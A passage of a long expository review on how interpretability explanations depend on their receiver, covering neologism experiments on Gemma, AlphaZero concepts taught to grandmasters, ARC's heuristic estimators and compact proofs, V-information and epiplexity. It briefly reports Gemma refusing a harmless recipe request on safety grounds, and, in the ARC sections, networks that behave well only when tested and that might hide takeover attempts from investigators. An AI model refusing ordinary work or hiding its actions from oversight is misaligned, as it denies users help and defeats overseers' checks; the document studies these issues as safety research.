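Another reply is that machines will come to share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the reverse once machines outperform people, and some evidence from chess supports them. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%.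 The study covers only one network, and a concept that is hard to read from a layer may still be there in another form.

Hewitt and colleagues tested their idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added new words to its vocabulary and trained only the lists of numbers that represent those words. One of the words stood for variety. When they asked the ordinary model to guess a number from 1 to 9, it mostly answered 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten truly random guesses would have had a 69% chance. Adding the new word to the prompt made the guesses much more varied.

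They also trained a word in the other direction, to capture which answers Gemma itself rates highly. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when asked for one that was extremely not "good", it declined on safety grounds. The answers Gemma scored lowest were often refusals, so people could learn something about its preferences from the word. The effect on the scores was modest, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

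### Can a longer description replace the new word?

A later experiment, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), compared invented words with descriptions in ordinary English. The researchers trained a word for each of seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, using 2,100 examples per word. They then asked the model what each word meant and put its reply into the prompt in place of the word. They scored both the word and the description by how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each one closed.

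| What the prompt contained | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| The model's own long description | 83% |
| The best one-word synonym it offered | 39% |
| The first one-word synonym it offered | 25% |

Long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words on average, which supports the reply that existing vocabulary is enough if length does not matter. But the results varied widely between concepts. The word that made the model overuse "like" closed 103% of the gap, while the description closed only 32%. For wrong answers, the description did better than the word. People had also chosen the seven concepts and could already name them, so these concepts are a weak test of whether English can express a concept that only a machine has.

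One synonym the model gave for the invented word that produced single-sentence answers was "lack". When the researchers asked the model for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median answer of another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" is a very short instruction for these two models, but a person who read it as an explanation of the invented word would not guess that it meant brevity.

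The learner in all of these experiments was a model, so they do not show how many bits it would take to teach a person a machine's concept, or whether the person could learn it at all.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides the most direct evidence about human learners. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes extracting candidate concepts from its activations and looking for positions that illustrated each one. Before involving any people, the researchers checked whether another AI player could learn each concept from its positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

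They then worked with four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title of some kind. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The grandmasters first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw between 36 and 48 puzzles.

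| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four improved, though the numbers are small. If the puzzles were spread evenly over the three phases, each phase had 12 to 16, and a gain of 6 points is a single puzzle. Comparing people with their own earlier scores also cannot show whether they learned a particular concept or got used to AlphaZero's style of play.

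The grandmasters learned from examples, without any new words. The study supports Ayonrinde's claim that people can learn concepts from an AI, but not the further claim that they need a new vocabulary to do so. Names might still have helped them discuss the concepts afterwards.

The result applies to unusual concepts and unusual people. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim borrow the idea of "proximity" from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that teaching works on what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. World champions are more likely than other players to be close enough to AlphaZero's ideas to learn them. A beginner could need far more teaching.

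### How reuse changes which explanation is shortest

In the copula example, a definition paid for itself after enough uses. More generally, suppose that a concept takes d bits to describe in words the reader already knows, and s bits to name with a new word. Teaching the word takes T bits. If the sender refers to the concept n times, the totals are:

existing words: d × n

new word: T + s × n

The new word gives the shorter total when n is greater than T / (d − s), which is 5 in the copula example.

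The number of bits needed to teach a new word, T, depends on the reader, so two readers who would use the word equally often can still rank the same explanations differently. In an invented example, a chess idea takes 60 bits to express in ordinary chess terms and 10 bits with a new word. Teaching the word takes 400 bits for a grandmaster and 2,000 for a club player.

| Uses | Existing words, either reader | New word, grandmaster | New word, club player |
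|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 450 | 2,050 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 600 | 2,200 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 1,400 | 3,000 |

At five uses, existing words are shorter for both readers, and at 100 uses the new word is shorter for both. The shorter option differs between the readers only between their break-even points of 8 and 40 uses, so the difference between them matters most for concepts that come up moderately often. The table assumes that the club player can learn the idea. If a reader could never learn a concept, T would be infinite and the new word would never be shorter.

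The same arithmetic gives a reason for Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's claim that successful words are neither too specific nor too general. The number of bits a new word saves is n × (d − s) − T. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would replace a long description, but almost nobody would use it twice. People use a word as general as "thing" constantly, but it replaces very little information. A word such as "doomscroll" succeeds because it saves a fair number of bits per use and people use it often.

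Adding a word to the vocabulary also makes the other words slightly longer to encode. If the receiver assigns the new word a probability of 1/16, the probability of every other word falls by a sixteenth, and its code becomes about 0.09 bits longer. An explanation that uses 1,000 of those other words needs 93 more bits to encode them. Naming every feature in a large network would therefore be a poor way to shorten explanations, even for a reader with a perfect memory.

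### The reader's question

Two people who know the same things can still need different explanations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives precision as an example. Someone who wants to steer a model may need only a rough explanation, while someone who must guarantee the safety of a critical system needs a much more exact one.

*Explanation for Whom?* (2026) argues that a developer and a regulator can read the same feature-attribution plot, a chart of how much each input contributed to a decision, and disagree about whether it has explained anything. Common standards such as faithfulness and sparsity are little help in judging how the plot relates to the reader's question, because they describe how it relates to the model.

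Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. The developer wants to know why the applicant's score fell after the latest update, and the regulator wants to know whether a different home address would have changed the decision. A plot that shows income carrying most of the weight may be accurate but answer neither question. If an explanation is wrong about the effect of the update, it needs correction bits when the receiver is the developer but none when the receiver is the regulator.

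*Explanation for Whom?* recommends a single shared record rather than a separate explanation for each audience. The record gives a marked answer to each of several legitimate questions, draws all the answers from the same decision, and leaves any differences between them visible. The paper calls this property hospitality. As an invented example, suppose that the facts common to three readers take 300 bits and the answer to each reader's question takes another 50. Three separate explanations take 1,050 bits in total, and a shared record takes 450. The shared record is shorter for the group, but each reader alone would need only a 350-bit explanation, so the receiver here may be an institution with several kinds of reader.

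### The cost of asking people

A computer can calculate the length of a file almost instantly, but finding out what a person knows takes interviews or tests. Herman (2017) warns in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that collecting the knowledge of an individual or a group is expensive and always incomplete. The same problem affects what Gauderis and colleagues call interpretation complexity, the reader's share of the length. Methods such as sparse autoencoders also need a score at every step of training, and no group of people could supply that many scores.

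Defenders of the human receiver can answer that people need not take part in every step. The AlphaZero study used a machine learner to remove most of the concepts and tested only the remaining few with grandmasters. This saves a great deal of human time, but if the machine fails to learn a concept that a grandmaster would have understood, that concept is removed before the human test, which therefore cannot reveal the mistake. The same problem applies to any method that trains on a stand-in and tests on people only at the end.

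The stand-in also has to match the intended reader. *HuTCH*, a method for highlighting teachable features in images, starts from the observation that explanations built on named concepts assume a familiarity with those concepts that a layperson may lack. It relies on a field expert to supply concepts that learners can pick up. This still requires consulting people, but one expert's work can serve many learners.

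### Explanations that merely persuade

Herman's main concern, however, is that people may reward the wrong explanations. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful to the model as its format allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some faithfulness to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or way of thinking. By this definition, even limiting an explanation's length is a form of persuasion, because it trades accuracy for ease of reading.

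Users tend to understand and trust models that match their expectations. Herman argues that when those expectations are wrong, evaluation by users will at some point favour explanations that match them, even if those explanations are less faithful or more complex. Publication can make this worse, since researchers imitate the methods that scored best. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) warns that false but convincing explanations lead to unsupported confidence in AI, which can be dangerous.

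Herman suggests separating the two tasks. A researcher might first fit a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, as faithfully as possible, even if it is 40 levels deep, and then cut it down to the 10 levels that a person can follow. The first step needs no human judges, and comparing the two trees shows how much accuracy the reader loses. Alternatively, Herman suggests adding the user's expectations to the training objective as an explicit term, weighted by how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. This lets the researcher adjust the influence of those expectations, but it again requires information about the user that is hard to obtain.

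The two-part code offers some protection against explanations that fit a reader's false beliefs, provided that the reader affects only the length of the first part and the model determines the corrections. Suppose a user wrongly believes that a loan model ignores home addresses. The explanation "it uses income and debt" fits this belief and takes 6 bits, but it leaves 200 bits of corrections. "It uses income, debt and address" surprises the user and takes 14 bits, but it leaves only 40 bits of corrections. The accurate explanation has the smaller total, 54 bits against 206, although users might prefer the other in a survey.

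This protection weakens when a method sets a limit on errors and then picks the simplest explanation within it, as Gauderis and colleagues do. With a limit of 100 bits, only the accurate explanation qualifies. With a limit of 250 bits, both explanations qualify, and the method picks the misleading one because it is 8 bits shorter for this user.

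## The view that the receiver can be a program

A program can take an explanation as input and calculate something from it. Researchers can then judge the explanation by how accurate the result is and how much computation it took. Because no person reads the explanation, people's mistaken expectations cannot favour it.

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does mainly theoretical research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. ARC wants to know how often a network would do something catastrophic. The obvious method, sampling, is to run the network on many random inputs and count the catastrophes, which is extremely slow when they are rare.

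Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, and each condition holds for one input in a million. Someone who knows from the network's structure that the conditions are independent can multiply the three probabilities and get 10^-18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million runs in total, while estimating the probability of all three together by sampling would take roughly 10^18 runs.

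A person can follow this example, but ARC expects most of the structure in neural networks to be far too complex for people to understand fully. The explanations it imagines are written in a formal language, and they may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human.

### The estimator and its inputs

The receiver in ARC's scheme is an estimator, an algorithm that estimates the network's average output. Its inputs are the network's parameters, an explanation of the network's structure, and a tolerance ε. A smaller tolerance demands a more accurate estimate but allows more time. The estimator may run for about as long as it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, and its error must satisfy:

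(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the network's outputs

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from sampling with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, for example, the estimator has to do at least as well as 10,000 random runs in about the same time. ARC conjectures that an estimator can always do this if it has a suitable explanation, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle.

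In a two-part code, every bit saved in the explanation reduces the total length. ARC only limits the explanation to a size proportional to the number of parameters in the network. Within that limit, an explanation's score depends on the error of the estimate and the time it takes, not on the explanation's length.

As described so far, the scheme allows an explanation that simply states the average output. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input, called the context, and requiring good estimates on average over randomly chosen contexts. The explanation cannot depend on which context is chosen, so it has to help with many contexts. Agreeing on a code book before seeing the data prevents a similar kind of cheating.

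### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC also requires the estimate to be mechanistic, a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator must deduce the average from the network's structure rather than generalise from examples.

ARC illustrates the difference with an estimator whose explanation contains nothing useful except a suggestion that a network's average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would return 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2^n, where n is the number of bits in each input, because it counts the hundred 1s it found and keeps the explanation's estimate of 0 for all the other inputs. For 20-bit inputs, that is about 0.0001.

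If the network really does output 1 every time, sampling gives the right answer, and the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong until a better explanation shows why the output is always 1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts this error because a trained network might behave well whenever someone tests it and badly elsewhere. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, and the rule applies to the network's components too. An estimator may still choose at random which inputs to check.

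### Results on untrained networks

The best results so far are for networks with random weights, which are untrained and so have no learned structure to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimator that never runs the network. It starts from the known input distribution and calculates each layer's summary statistics from those of the layer before. These statistics include averages, variances and correlations among several activations at once.

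The researchers tested networks with 256 units per layer. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

The method was especially good at estimating rare events. With a budget equivalent to about 5,700 random runs, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. At such low probabilities, sampling with that budget is worse than always guessing zero.

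In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. He compares trained networks to the inductive step, which he expects to be much harder. Even the base case is unfinished for deep networks. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd offered $100,000 in prizes for better methods. The first phase used networks with 32 layers, and one contestant, jamesrahenry, reported in *predicting a network without running* that sampling was still the best approach for them. ARC predicts in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms will avoid sampling entirely.

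### Trained networks with up to 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, compared with billions in large language models. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

ARC treats an explanation of such a network as a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. ARC checks whether the explanation is complete using surprise accounting, which counts in bits the coincidences that the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. ARC claims full understanding when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

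| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood |

The smallest of these networks divides its possible inputs into a few regions and applies a simple formula in each. ARC's explanation uses 14 bits to check the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 bits to check which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions, and 22 bits to check that the coefficients are almost equal in the remaining two regions. The total is about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible amount of optimisation for the network to have needed. The explanation predicts one error in about 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate.

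Checking regions one by one does not work for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

For the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. Several of them track the largest number so far with one position left out, and the researchers used this idea to build a larger network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. An incomplete explanation like this can be useful to a human receiver but nearly useless to the estimator program, which cannot yet use it to match the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that nobody has worked out, and the errors in the approximate descriptions add up.

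So far, people have found these explanations by hand and can read them. ARC calls the analysis a warm-up for methods that would find explanations automatically. The collection tests ARC's standard for a complete explanation, but it contains no explanation that works for a program and that humans cannot understand.

### Compact proofs

An earlier method used a stricter receiver, a program that checks proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers worked out how the networks did this and used their findings to prove a minimum accuracy for each network.

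Each proof consists of a general argument that a particular calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design, and a record of that calculation for one network. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues approximate a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They measure a proof's quality by how close the accuracy it guarantees is to the true accuracy.

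A brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. A trivial proof establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network and takes almost no work to check. Proofs between these extremes use knowledge of the network to avoid running it on every sequence.

The networks find the largest number by attending more strongly to larger numbers and copying the one that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The "cubic" proof uses this and the network's division into separate paths to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. The "sub-cubic" proofs also use the pattern of attention. They group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume they have the worst possible effect.

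| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, with a better approximation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Trivial | Almost none | 0% |

The best proof depends on how much computation the checker can do. With a limit of 10 million operations, it could not finish the cubic proof and would have to use a sub-cubic one. With no limit, the brute-force proof would be best. The instruction to try every input is also very short, so a measure of description length that ignores computing time would rank brute force highly even though that proof gives no insight. Knowledge of the network is useful to the checker because operations are counted.

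Gross and colleagues tested whether their measure tracks understanding. The shorter proofs left fewer aspects of the network unexplained. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually tighter when the simplified account of attention was closer to what the network did. This suggests that the same explanations can suit both a proof checker and a person, but the evidence is limited because the researchers wrote the proofs from their own understanding of one simple task. They also report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

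The explanation and the proof can come from different researchers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present compact proofs as a way to evaluate any causal explanation of a network's mechanism, by giving a verifier program the explanation and the network's weights.

### Why ARC considers proofs too strict

A proof has to hold even if the parts of the network it leaves unexplained behave as badly as possible. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting error terms can grow quickly. The error was small when they simplified the combined attention calculation, but when they simplified each of its component matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee became useless.

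The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) concludes that proofs are unworkable for large networks. A proof would have to rule out every harmful interaction between parts, including coincidences nobody has reason to expect. Similarly, almost all mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, since the digits show no pattern, but nobody has proved it.

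ARC therefore prefers heuristic explanations, which assume there is no further structure until someone points it out, and whose conclusions can then change. Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied this approach to the task of finding the largest number. ARC reports that the resulting estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the guarantees from the proofs were.

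Wu found it confusing to separate the estimator from the explanation in this setting, so he treated them as a single object. The separation matters for measuring length, because a fact built into the estimator adds nothing to the length of the explanation. Müller's second machine, which prints a million coin tosses on receiving a 0, is an extreme case of this problem. The matching sampling principle limits the problem by requiring one estimator to work for every network of a given design.

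Giving up proofs also makes explanations harder to check. A proof checker rejects an invalid argument, but ARC does not require its estimator to detect a false explanation. For example, if a training process tries many sets of parameters and keeps one that happens to behave very unusually, an algorithm that tracks the training can report this but may have no short proof of it. ARC estimates that verification would multiply the permitted computing time by the size of the network's parameters, and does not expect this to be feasible. It instead relies on the algorithm that produces the explanation to be accurate on average over training runs.

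### What a program gains as a receiver

Using a program as the receiver removes much of the uncertainty about what information the receiver has. Researchers can publish the program's code and specify its computing budget, so anyone can repeat the measurement without interviewing or testing people.

Unlike people, a program can also score explanations quickly enough to guide training. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small random network to imitate another, without running either on sampled inputs. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

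The largest potential gain is scale, because an explanation written for an estimator doesn't have to be simple enough for a human to learn, as AlphaZero's concepts had to be for a grandmaster. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to lead it in 2026, gives the example of a chess-playing network in the discussion below *Returning to ARC* (2026). An explanation of the network should predict how often it wins from a given position more efficiently than playing out games, but it would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a human.

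This advantage is still hypothetical. Christiano sees a less than 50% chance that explanations are about as easy to find as the behaviour they explain. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI far surpasses human researchers.

### Who chooses the question?

A program can estimate the probability of a catastrophe only after someone has defined "catastrophe". One commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that a network's weights determine what it computes but not which features of the computation matter for human purposes. Another distinguishes verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification was the right one. An explanation might account perfectly for how a network detects "diamonds" without showing whether the network detects real diamonds or only pictures of them.

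Someone must also decide whether to rely on the answer. An estimate of 10^-18 is not reassuring if the network can produce catastrophic outputs that the program doesn't label as catastrophic, or if the explanation omits an important piece of structure.

Christiano replies that people can ask about things they would be able to recognise. The estimator would never report that a network is "trying" to take over, but someone could use it to estimate how likely an investigation of an incident would be to find something horribly wrong. He expects that probability to rise sharply if a takeover attempt began. People could use the method for questions that they could in principle settle by investigation but could not investigate every time. He concedes that the method could fail if the network hid its actions even from the investigators, and calls it "far from bulletproof".

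Defenders of program receivers can add that human readers also have to choose their questions, as a developer and a regulator must when they read the same explanation of a loan decision. With a program, people need to understand the question and have grounds for relying on the estimator, but they don't need to understand the explanation of every network. That is still demanding, and *A Mike's-Eye View* describes the choice of what to align AI to as the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

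A readable explanation can also reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. If it lists home address among the reasons for rejecting a loan, a regulator may notice a problem they had not suspected. An estimator could calculate how often a different address would change the decision, but only if someone had thought to ask about addresses.

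## The view that a length means nothing until its receiver is named

People who argue that the receiver should be a human reader or a program usually have a particular purpose in mind. Some theorists leave the choice open by making the receiver a variable in the definition, so nobody can calculate a score without first saying who or what will use the explanation.

### Interpretability relative to a target model

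Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, gave an early definition of this kind. They call the receiver the target model. It can be a human, a simple statistical model or even "an entity with superhuman capabilities". The target model attempts a task, a procedure gives it some information, and it attempts the task again. If its expected error is e before and e′ after, the procedure is δ-interpretable for that target model when:

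e′ ≤ δ × e

A δ of 0.5 means the information at least halved the error, so smaller values are better. The target model must also stay within its original class of models. A linear model, for example, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It can use new weights or advice about which inputs to include, but it cannot use a fact about how two inputs interact, however short the description of that fact is.

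The main example is a model that predicts patients' medical costs. Health researchers had a complex model that used 264 diagnostic categories and a linear model that used only 32 and that experts could interpret easily. The average error was 96.52% of the mean cost for the complex model and 103.64% for the linear one. The researchers then added 19 of the 264 categories to the linear model, reducing its error to 95.83%. Dividing 95.83 by 103.64 gives a δ of about 0.925.

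Adding 19 inputs makes the linear model bigger, so one could object that it no longer belongs to its original class. In *TIP*, a longer version of the paper, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018) reply that the class consists of whatever the experts consider interpretable, and that the experts could still follow the larger model. The target model is a program, but human judgement determines which versions of it are allowed.

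*TIP* also describes tests on images of handwritten digits, in which complex models taught a simple one. The simple model's improvement depended on the teacher's accuracy and on the teacher's complexity relative to its own. The best source of an explanation can therefore vary with the receiver too.

Since δ is a ratio of errors, it does not count the bits in the message. A procedure that sends a million numbers can get the same score as one that sends the names of 19 categories.

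### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure in bits how much a limited receiver can learn from data. They represent the receiver as a set of predictors, V, such as all linear models or all programs that finish within a certain time. Each predictor takes evidence X and assigns a probability to every possible value of an unknown Y. Its log-loss is the number of bits needed to encode the true value of Y using those probabilities.

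The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest expected log-loss that predictors in V can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log2 P(Y | X) among the predictors in V

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictors do not see X. The V-information is the drop in V-entropy once they see it:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The definition requires that predictors can always ignore X, so V-information, which is an average over cases, is never negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single cases, which is negative when the model would have done better without the input. An explanation could likewise help a receiver on average but mislead it about particular inputs.

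If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Shannon's measure therefore also has a receiver, with unlimited computing power. If V is a suitable family of linear predictors, V-information is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

Data can contain a lot of information that a particular receiver cannot use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a representation that encodes Y in a highly nonlinear form. How much of the information about Y a predictor can use depends on how complex a pattern it can express and which patterns it learns most easily.

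### An encrypted message

Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encryption. Suppose someone intercepts a message stating whether an opponent will attack tomorrow. The two answers are equally likely beforehand, so learning the answer provides one bit of information. The opponent encrypted the message with RSA, which uses a public key to encrypt messages and a private key to decrypt them. The public key is known, so a receiver with unlimited computing power could work out the private key and read the message.

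| Receiver | Text it reads | Bits still needed | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power | Encrypted | 0 | 1 bit |
| Ordinary reader without the key | Encrypted | About 1 | About 0 bits |
| Ordinary reader after decryption | Plain | 0 | 1 bit |

In Shannon's theory, the encrypted and plain texts contain the same information about the attack. The data processing inequality states that no calculation on X can increase its mutual information with Y, so decryption cannot add any. But for the ordinary reader, decryption raises the usable information from about zero to one bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the inequality, because processing can make existing information more usable without creating new information.

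The reader needs the private key to decrypt the text, and the bits used to send it count as teaching. V-information includes neither the bits in the key nor the computation needed for decryption. If V already contains a predictor with the right key built in, the encrypted text provides one bit of V-information from the start.

Explaining a neural network resembles decryption in this respect. Someone with the network's weights could in principle calculate its output for any input, so by Shannon's measure an explanation of the weights would add no information. Yet Gauderis and colleagues observe that a network's behaviour remains opaque even to someone who knows its low-level components completely. An explanation is useful only because its receiver has limited time and computing power.

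### Structure and apparent randomness

V-entropy is the number of bits a receiver still needs when it uses the best predictor in V. It omits the bits needed to describe that predictor, so it covers only the second part of a two-part code. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add the first part. They also object that V-entropy limits the time a predictor takes to run but ignores the time needed to find it.

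Their definition starts with a time limit, T. It considers every program that can generate samples of the data and calculate their probabilities within that limit, and selects the program P that minimises:

length of P + average of −log2 P(data)

The length of the selected program is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"). It measures how much structure a receiver with this time limit can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random to that receiver.

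A repeating string has little entropy and little epiplexity. A string of coin tosses has high entropy but very low epiplexity, because a very short program that gives every string the same probability does as well as any other program.

The time limit matters most for pseudorandom numbers. A pseudorandom generator might turn a random 256-bit seed into a million bits that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. A receiver with unlimited time needs only the seed and the generator, which take a few hundred bits plus a short program. Finzi and colleagues prove that for efficient programs, the output of a secure generator has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity, so a receiver limited to such programs needs about a million bits.

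A time limit still only partly describes a receiver. Program length also depends on the programming language, by up to the constant in the invariance theorem, and on what the receiver already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, gives the example of a simulator that generates financial crises. A model can learn a lot of structure from the simulated prices, but their epiplexity can drop sharply if the model is given the simulator's code.

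### Two ways to estimate epiplexity

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. They measure the number of bits needed to reproduce a network's training, because listing all of its weights could greatly overstate how much it has learned.

In the first method, the sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes a batch of data using the network's current predictions, both sides train on that batch, and they continue with the next. The total number of bits describes both the data and the trained network. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the data with the trained network gives an estimate for the network alone.

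Suppose five batches take 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, or 20 in total. The finished network would need 2 bits for each batch, or 10 in total, so the network itself accounts for the other 10. On a graph of the training loss, those 10 bits are the area between the curve and the final loss. The area is small for coin tosses, where the loss never falls, and for a simple pattern, where it falls almost at once.

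This estimate is heuristic, because the difference between two upper limits is not necessarily an upper limit. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) provides firmer support by proving that the area is an upper limit on one description length of the trained weights. The code for that description length uses the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces on the given inputs, so it suits a receiver who knows both the algorithm and the inputs.

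The second method uses a teacher network and a student network. The teacher usually learns from the real data and generates artificial examples on which the student trains. Because the receiver has a copy of the student, the sender can convey each example using a number of bits roughly equal to the divergence of the teacher's predictions from the student's. Summing this divergence over training gives the student's description length. The result is an explicit code with a known running time.

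*Requential Coding* (2026), which introduces the second method, also describes its limits. The code describes only the student, not the teacher, and researchers must run the whole training process to find the code's length. Using the code to send the network would take far too long, because the encoder's running time grows exponentially with the divergence. The method is therefore mainly a way to measure a model's size.

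Finzi and colleagues report that the first estimate is usually several times larger than the second, while the second takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute. The two estimates mostly rank datasets by epiplexity in the same order, though nothing guarantees this. Finzi and colleagues recommend the first for rough comparisons and the second when accuracy matters.

### Experiments with simple rules

One of their experiments used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and the rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so eight bits are enough to specify any rule.

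The researchers trained transformers to predict the state of a row of 64 cells 48 steps after a given starting state. They measured the information in 100 million tokens of these later states.

| Rule | Behaviour | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Almost none | Maximal |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | High | Medium |

A receiver with enough time to apply the rule 48 times could use the same short simulator in all three cases, with eight bits to specify the rule. The large differences in the table arise because the transformers could not do this within their limits.

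In another experiment with rule 54, the transformers had to predict 64 steps ahead. Some predicted the final state directly, while others first wrote out every fourth intermediate state. With little computing power, the direct models gave the shorter total description. Their epiplexity rose as they received more computing power and learned more of the patterns that travel along the row. Above a threshold of computing power, the step-by-step models gave the shorter total description and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because these models had learned to apply the simple rule itself.

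Here the difference in computing power alone reverses the ranking. A long account of the moving patterns is best for the weaker receiver, and a short rule applied many times is best for the stronger one. Finzi and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon in natural data, where more computing power usually reveals more structure.

They also compared 5-billion-token samples of English text, chess games and small images under a limit of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. The text had the most epiplexity. The images had the least, even though they contained the most information in total, because over 99% of their information was random at that limit.

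### Little use on explanations so far

Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for choosing training data, and they look for data with a lot of it. Someone choosing an explanation instead wants to reduce the total number of bits a receiver needs. Gauderis and colleagues, who apply description length to explanations, mention epiplexity only as a direction for future work.

Finzi and colleagues also define both quantities for a receiver who already has a particular string, so their definitions could be applied with an explanation as the string and a record of the network's behaviour as the data. In an invented example, a receiver without the explanation needs 5,000 bits for structure and 20,000 bits for whatever still looks random. With the explanation, the receiver needs 2,000 and 18,000. If the explanation takes 1,000 bits to send, the total falls from 25,000 to 21,000 bits.

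V-information is harder to apply to a single explanation. The definition already uses the best predictor in V for the behaviour, so adding one fixed fact to its input cannot improve it. Researchers would need many behaviours, each paired with an explanation, such as a thousand features with their descriptions, and would measure how much the descriptions improve prediction on average.

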